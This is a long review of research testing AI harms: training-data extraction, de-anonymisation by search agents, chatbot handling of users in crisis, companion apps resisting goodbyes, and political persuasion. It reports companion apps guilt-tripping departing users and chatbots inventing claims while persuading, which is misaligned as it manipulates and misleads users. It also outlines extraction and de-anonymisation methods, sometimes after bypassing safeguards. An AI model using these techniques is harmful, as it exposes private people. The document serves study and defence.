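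The experiment measured people's decisions rather than confabulation itself, and the participants were imagining symptoms, without the fear or urgency of a real illness. The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. But even then, a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem, so the gains on closed-book tests since 2025 would not be enough to make users' decisions better. Command R+ could search the web, and its users did no better than the others. A newer model might do better by asking about missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

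More recent evidence from office work also shows a gap between test scores and practical use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

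## Laboratory tests of what models reveal and infer about people

In privacy tests, unlike confabulation tests, the harmful answer is often a correct one, such as a stranger's real phone number. Researchers have tested whether models can reproduce personal details memorised in training, infer facts that a writer never stated, and work out who wrote an anonymous text (de-anonymisation).

### Why models store passages

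A network can predict most prose from general patterns, but phone numbers and birthdays follow no pattern, so it can predict them only by storing them. Training adjusts the weights towards a page each time the page appears in the data. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) cites a theoretical result that some memorisation is necessary for near-optimal performance on natural data, and research that traced much successful extraction to duplicated pages in web data. But in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition accounted for less than 24% of the variation in which personal details a model stored.

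Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold training data, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output it. Researchers usually claim extraction only when at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 37 words) match the training data. Cooper criticises a study that claimed to recover up to 90% of some books but counted matches of only five words, which can easily arise by chance. Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so tests of personal details need other safeguards against coincidence.

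### Extraction from GPT-2 to current models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues picked out 1,800 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-2 that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help they confirmed that over 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Many experts had assumed that a model could not have memorised much if it predicted new text almost as well as its training text, as GPT-2 did. All the extracted text was already public, but the person had posted those contact details for a software project, and the model could reproduce them for strangers in unrelated contexts.

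Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found an attack that made ChatGPT output training text 150 times as often as earlier attacks had. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200. ChatGPT had at first seemed much safer because post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The attack worked only on that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

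Later commercial models also had this weakness. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web, so these results are better evidence about the safeguards than about the risk to someone whose phone number appears on one page.

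In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested directly whether models repeat personal details from their training data. They used Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, and gave each model the text that came just before an email address, phone number or IP address in a training document. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of 483 such details exactly, and the smallest model reproduced 2.7%. Someone trying to extract personal details from a commercial chatbot would rarely have the preceding text.

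That text can also reveal the answer. If it contains the name Jane Smith and her employer's web address, a model can guess her email address without having memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* The largest model they tested completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers, mostly where the prompt already contained nearly all of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When they excluded such cases, the rate fell almost to zero.

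In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked models for 200 real email addresses of employees at Enron, whose emails a US regulator made public, and for 100 invented ones. They left out addresses that a model could guess from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of the real addresses. After further training on 1,052 trivia questions that contained no email addresses, it produced 37.0%. The models never produced an invented address, so the rise did not come from lucky guesses. DeepSeek refused no less often than before, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

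These results may be compatible with Luo's, because DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Luo's largest model, and researchers have circulated the Enron emails since 2004. Together, these results and Luo's suggest that large models store some personal details, but they don't show how many details about ordinary people a current chatbot would give out.

### Inferring what a writer did not say

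A model can infer a private fact that was never in its training data, so cleaning the data would not prevent the inference. For example, a Reddit user complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the user in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make such turns. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of attribute inference. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles and labelling eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. They estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

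The researchers inferred the labels from the Reddit users' posts, with help from forum names and web searches that GPT-4 did not have, and did not ask the users whether the labels were correct. The 85.5% therefore measures the model's agreement with well-informed people. If the model and the researchers drew the same wrong conclusion from a stereotype, the model's answer counted as correct. The study is good evidence that a model can do a human profiler's work cheaply, but weaker evidence that the profiles are true.

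Staab and colleagues also gave a GPT-4 chatbot secret instructions to find out a user's age, sex and where they lived. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user and was told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed 59.2% of them correctly. Real users may be more guarded than the simulated ones, or less guarded, especially with a chatbot designed to be warm.

Later systems automated more of the profiling. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites one called AutoProfiler, which extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy. Its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to match the profiles to names.

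### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Lermen and colleagues used AI models to identify people from their online posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names and links. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent, a model that can search the web on its own. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

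Recall is the share of all targets that the agent named correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of its named matches that were correct, here 226 of 251, or 90%. At 90% precision, 1,000 of every 10,000 reported matches would name the wrong person, compared with 100 at 99% precision. Someone wrongly named could be harassed or arrested over a post that another person wrote.

Reporting only the most confident matches raises an attacker's precision but lowers recall. When Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, recall was 54% at 90% precision and 45% at 99%. An older statistical method had a recall of 0.1%. Recall was also much higher for people who wrote more. In a test on Reddit users' film comments, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% for those who mentioned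 ten or more.

Newer models can also de-anonymise people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 imaginary interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Kimi K3, correctly named 47–48% of the people. Three open-weight models named 15–28% without web search, so what a model learns in training can also help it de-anonymise people, and cutting off its web access would not remove the risk.

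Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews about people's use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing names. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Lermen's team picked out 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and believed it had identified nine of them. Neither group had the true names to check against.

Models can identify a person in anonymous data even when the user doesn't ask for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave models two tables of customer or staff records, one of them anonymous, with one person in common. The models were asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. The match was easy to make because each table had only ten records.

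### Easier targets, lower costs

People who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably less careful about staying anonymous than a whistleblower would be. Researchers use them because scoring the test requires knowing who they are, and unmasking people who want to stay anonymous would be unethical. Lermen and colleagues accept that testing on such people may overstate recall, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among ordinary targets. Even if they are right, fewer correct identifications would lower precision. If the agent correctly identified only a tenth as many of the 338 people and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

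The main tests also gave every target a matching account to find, whereas many people in a real search would have none. Lermen and colleagues derive the effect:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a matching account, and R is recall. W is the share of targets with a matching account whom the system matches to the wrong one, and F is the share of the other targets for whom it reports any match. Suppose R is 50%, and W and F are both 1%. If every target has a matching account, precision is 98%, and about 200 of 10,000 reported matches are false. If only one target in 100 has a matching account, precision drops to 33%, and about 6,700 of 10,000 reported matches are false.

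A stricter confidence threshold would help. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their system could keep 90% precision with 9% recall even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. But the system would then have to falsely match only about one in a million people who have no match, and they tested only about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be one in 2,000, and about 98% of the reported matches would then be false.

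A skilled investigator could also find many of these names by hand. Lermen and colleagues agree, and say the main change is the cost, which was $1–4 per profile for their agent. This matters less to a stalker with one target, who could always have spent a weekend searching, than to a government with 10,000 anonymous critics, which could now search for all of them for $10,000–40,000 and might not care about a thousand false matches. The fall in cost is a serious concern even if the published recall figures are too high.

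These experiments show what models can do but don't measure how often people are harmed. Ko and colleagues say that their case studies cannot show how often such identification happens in practice. In one case study, they selected 30 ChatGPT conversations with private content and identified one person, a member of their own research group. Estimating harm requires other evidence, including records of actual leaks and regulators' decisions.

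### Defences and their limits

Developers can remove duplicates and personal details from training data, though Carlini and colleagues warn that removing duplicates cannot prevent every leak. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one training example can influence the model, usually by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model trained this way from the start. Tests detected no memorisation, but the model was less capable than models trained normally.

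Differential privacy does not stop a model from drawing conclusions about text it is given. The usual protection is to remove names and places, but this leaves many clues behind. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on details that people had stated outright.

Wen and Li compared six defences on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. The table gives the average share of people identified across 12 set-ups.

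| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 62% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 48% |
| Masking names and similar details, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Deleting the marked passages | 35% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Adding false details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Interviews full of false details are also of little use to researchers.

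Telling the model not to identify anyone gave the lowest average, but an attacker can leave that instruction out. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting stopped naming people, while Llama 4 Maverick correctly named slightly more of them than before. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Such instructions can also interfere with legitimate work. In Ko's experiment, when the user asked about a particular customer, a privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's identifications from 98% to 3%, but it also cut the model's success at the user's task from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's identifications fell from 85% to 2%, while its success at the task fell by only five percentage points.

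Some services forward people's prompts to AI companies without saying who sent them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that, at a lenient 10% false acceptance rate, a company could link at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a set of coding chats and about 10% in a general set. Rewriting the prompts still left users largely exposed.

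AI companies could try to detect and block de-anonymisation, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that online platforms limit automated collection and bulk downloads of users' posts. They did not test how much this would help, and it would not protect posts that someone has already copied.

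## Scripted tests of chatbots with users in crisis and users who say goodbye

Researchers who audit chatbots' replies to people in crisis either write the user's lines in advance or have a second language model play the user. The second model works from a character description and adapts to each reply. Writing the lines in advance makes chatbots easier to compare, but the conversation is less natural.

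Early audits, including those of 2025, graded single replies. Many replies were inadequate and chatbots differed widely, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). Nepal's team instead tested what a chatbot does after it recommends help and the user declines.

### When a user refuses help

In September 2026 the team ran 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all. Every conversation began with one of 15 lines that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a therapist or a friend, the scripted user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This went on until the chatbot stopped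 recommending help or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed in how many times the user refused help before they stopped recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal at least half the time.

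| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject | Asked about safety, of replies to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked last on persistence, but it asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal and usually recommended help again once the subject had changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked first on persistence. It repeated its referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe. DeepSeek V4 Pro's record is more worrying than either of these, because it dropped the referral early and hardly ever returned to it.

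The chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 4.3 refusals from users who said they intended to act, and 3.0 from those who expressed only a wish to be dead. The difference was larger after the change of subject, when the chatbots recommended help again in 68% of conversations with the first group and 40% with the second.

The researchers tested two successive versions of each of five chatbots, and every newer version was less persistent in recommending help to users who refused it. The two large declines were in OpenAI's models, whose average persistence fell by about half. GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended help after ten refusals in 66% of conversations, compared with 21% for GPT-6 Luna. Persistence declined slightly in Google's Gemini Flash and was already close to zero in Anthropic's two models. The data cannot show why persistence fell. One possible cause is training on users'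 approval, since someone who has refused help three times is unlikely to give a fourth referral a thumbs-up.

One language model decided whether each reply contained a referral, and a second coded the rest of its content. They agreed about referrals in 98.6% of replies, so the persistence figures are fairly reliable. The other measures are less reliable because only one person checked them, on 100 replies.

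The team also reached the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters that companies may add to their apps. ChatGPT, for example, automatically blocks some replies that go against its safety training and suggests a break during very long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Testing ChatGPT's default model through the interface therefore doesn't fully test the app.

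### How persistent a chatbot should be

Nepal and colleagues say it is unknown how persistently a chatbot should encourage a user in crisis to get help. They find it hard to justify stopping after one refusal, because people often refuse at first. Most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide do not call it, and those with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to get help.

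The chatbots that stopped early also tended to offer themselves as the user's support instead. Ranking the chatbots by persistence gave nearly the reverse of ranking them by how often they did this (a correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be an exact reversal). Claude Opus 5, for instance, answered a user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," although it also asked about the user's safety.

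Repeating a referral may put people off, however. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites research by Kaveladze and colleagues in which replies heavy with referrals reduced people's motivation to seek help. Suicide-prevention courses for the public teach people to ask what is stopping someone from getting help, such as the cost or a bad experience with a doctor, and then to work on that problem. The chatbots asked about such obstacles in only 2% of the 8,818 replies in which they urged the user to seek help.

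Scripted tests cannot show which approach is best, because they involve no real users who might seek help afterwards. Showing that would take an experiment that measures whether real people contact a crisis line, a clinician or a friend.

### California's companion chatbot law

Since January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has required companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, they must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and they must publish the protocol's details on their websites. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

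The law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, so it may cover some general chatbots as well as companion apps. All 17 chatbots in Nepal's audit made the kind of referral the law requires. But the law does not specify what should happen if the user refuses the referral, or require testing by anyone outside the company. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

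From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They do not have to report how many users expressed suicidal thoughts, so the figures will not give a referral rate. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the company had become better at detecting them, or that its chatbot was repeating referrals.

In September 2026 California's governor went further for children by signing a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

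### Simulated teenagers

Nepal's scripted user refused help in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the user more flexible by having GPT-5.6 Terra play a teenager for up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios, which were about people aged 13 to 17. When a chatbot offered help or set a limit, such as declining to make a diagnosis, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it twice, with the teenager accepting once and declining once. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded them against 22 safety criteria.

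The overall failure rate was 43.3%. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario, so this rate is not the share of conversations that went wrong. A chatbot with an independent 6% chance of failing in each version would fail at least one of nine about 43% of the time. In the matched conversations, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

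The researchers then repeated the test with standing instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. The overall failure rate fell to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly in 52% of the cases with indirect signs of suicide risk.

The instructions also had uneven effects when the teenager resisted. When the teenager declined help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instructions but by only 1.6 with them. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, the failure rate on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the instructions and by 9.9 with them.

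Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they generated before replying. In 6% of the cases examined, this reasoning mentioned a risk but put off or skipped a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. Deferring to refusals in this way may also explain some of the abrupt changes in Nepal's audit.

The two studies also show that a single measure of safety can mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash was still recommending help after ten refusals in 89% of Nepal's conversations. But without the added instructions, it had the highest failure rate in SAFE-Teen, at 62.4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest, at 14.0%.

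Mock and colleagues checked their automated grader against clinicians, and it matched the majority view in 91% of 612 judgements. Most of these judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 that graded a reply, agreement was weaker (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the exact failure rates are uncertain. Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. In the medical experiment with 1,298 adults, simulated patients did much better than real people and their results did not predict real people's mistakes, which is a reason for caution about the simulated teenagers.

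### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. The company published this after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

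OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). The 95% figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and a reply can meet the company's standard without repeating a referral, so the figure does not contradict the decline in persistence that Nepal's team measured.

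Neither of the large audits tests this weakness well, because their conversations were short. Those in Nepal's audit averaged about 16 replies and those in SAFE-Teen had at most 20 exchanges, while some people talk to the same chatbot for years. Many of the chatbots in Nepal's audit also dropped the referral in their second reply, too early for conversation length to be the cause.

Nepal and colleagues cite work in which chatbots increasingly took on professional roles during long conversations about mental health. They also cite evidence that chatbots can amplify a user's psychological vulnerabilities as a conversation continues, though newer models did so less often. Mock and colleagues cite a study suggesting that models become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts in deeper conversations.

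*When Chatbots Accommodate* examined chatbot responses on three platforms already in use. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. In exploratory comparisons, it also probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. An audit that starts each conversation fresh, with a user who has no history, would miss both patterns.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

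A company that earns money from a companion app through advertisements or subscriptions has a reason to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

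Five of the six apps sometimes used emotional pressure. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were implying that leaving would hurt the companion, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physically holding the user back. A few replies ignored the goodbye.

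Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can work without them. The paper's headline figure of 37% manipulative replies excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. The abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real", but the researchers sent them from a list after GPT-4o had written the user's side of the chat.

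This audit tested the apps themselves, with whatever instructions and filters the companies had added, but it could not establish why the replies were manipulative. The companies may have instructed the models to reply this way, or the models may have learned to do so in training. On three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those characters may have been written to be possessive.

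Users said goodbye in only 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, though they did so much more often in long ones. If users of the other five apps said goodbye equally often, about 4% of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply of this kind.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit, assigned at random. People who got the neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. With the other four tactics, people stayed for an average of 42 to 63 seconds.

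The paper's claim that manipulation increases engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages in the group with the largest increase. The gain in time was 82 seconds. Part of the increase may be ordinary conversation, since someone told there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

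A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a third, 1,137 people read an exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 43 after "one more thing", 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion begged the user not to go, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. The tactic that kept people longest, "one more thing", therefore made them no more likely than a neutral reply to say they would stop using the app, and a company that tracked only engagement and complaints would have reason to keep it.

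Users who recognise the tactic may resist it better. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity drew people in less when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

### People who try to leave a companion

The participants in the first experiment unsurprisingly felt little guilt, since they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a companion's simulated distress triggers the urge to care for someone in need, and predicts a stronger effect in people who are more attached. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, and cite Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions. Neither paper tests its hypotheses.

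Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults in seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps and others used general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Several users described a companion that seemed to need them. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. A woman said hers kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she said yes. When another woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another companion.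 A user had based that character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything the company designed.

The study cannot show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had posted about their relationships. Ten of the 16 participants were still in one. The study does show forms of pressure that a single scripted goodbye would miss. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. It had also once encouraged her when she said she wanted to go out and talk to people, though it added, "But until then, you always have me."

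## Randomised experiments on political persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion test whether talking to a chatbot changes what people believe, how they plan to vote or what they do. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a policy, spend a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the policy again. A randomly chosen control group chats about something neutral or has no conversation. The difference between the groups' final ratings is the estimated persuasive effect.

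### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, run with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. According to the paper's methods section, 42,357 different people took part, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they joined. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) uses the larger count, giving it as nearly 77,000 participants.

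Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra shift (points) | Shift without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
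| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably came from OpenAI's post-training. That difference was larger than the 3.2-point gain the researchers predict from using 100 times as much computing power.

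The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The method resembles ordinary post-training but optimises for persuasion instead of approval. It made a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who want a persuasive chatbot can therefore build one without going through a company that might refuse them. The paper reports gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting.

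Personal information helped much less, even when the model had the participant's age, sex, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. Models can infer some of these facts from a person's posts, but in these experiments such facts added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

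The two teams reached different results on whether conversation persuades people more than a static message. Argyle's team found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In Hackenburg's much larger experiments, a conversation moved opinion more than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

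### More claims, more errors

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen first and argue later. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check all 466,769 claims the chatbots made. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

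The researchers also estimated how far someone could shift opinion by combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinion moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims each. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one each.

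The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If he is right, a campaign could spread falsehoods just by asking a chatbot for as many facts as possible.

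### Voters in three elections

On the same day, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on voters during real election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiments involved 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

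In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to Waldron, this was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, but Czarnek, quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, puts the figure at 2.3. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris.

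Here too, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the other side, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. The experiments also measured voting intentions rather than actual votes.

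### Chatbots against human persuaders

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) randomly assigned Americans to talk with one of four chatbots, watch a 30–60 second video of a person making a political case, or watch an unrelated video. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to a state's residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video of the advocate by 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8).

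A second comparison, on the minimum wage, failed because the human video appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. This gave 5.9 points for the human advocate and 13.6 for the chatbots. In November 2025 they retested Grok 4 and tested three newer models, without a human comparison.

The chatbots had more time to persuade people than a campaign advertisement does. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times as many as a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment fairly compares a chatbot with an advertisement, but it doesn't show that the chatbot argued better than a person would have in the same conversation.

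*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems in the same kind of text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

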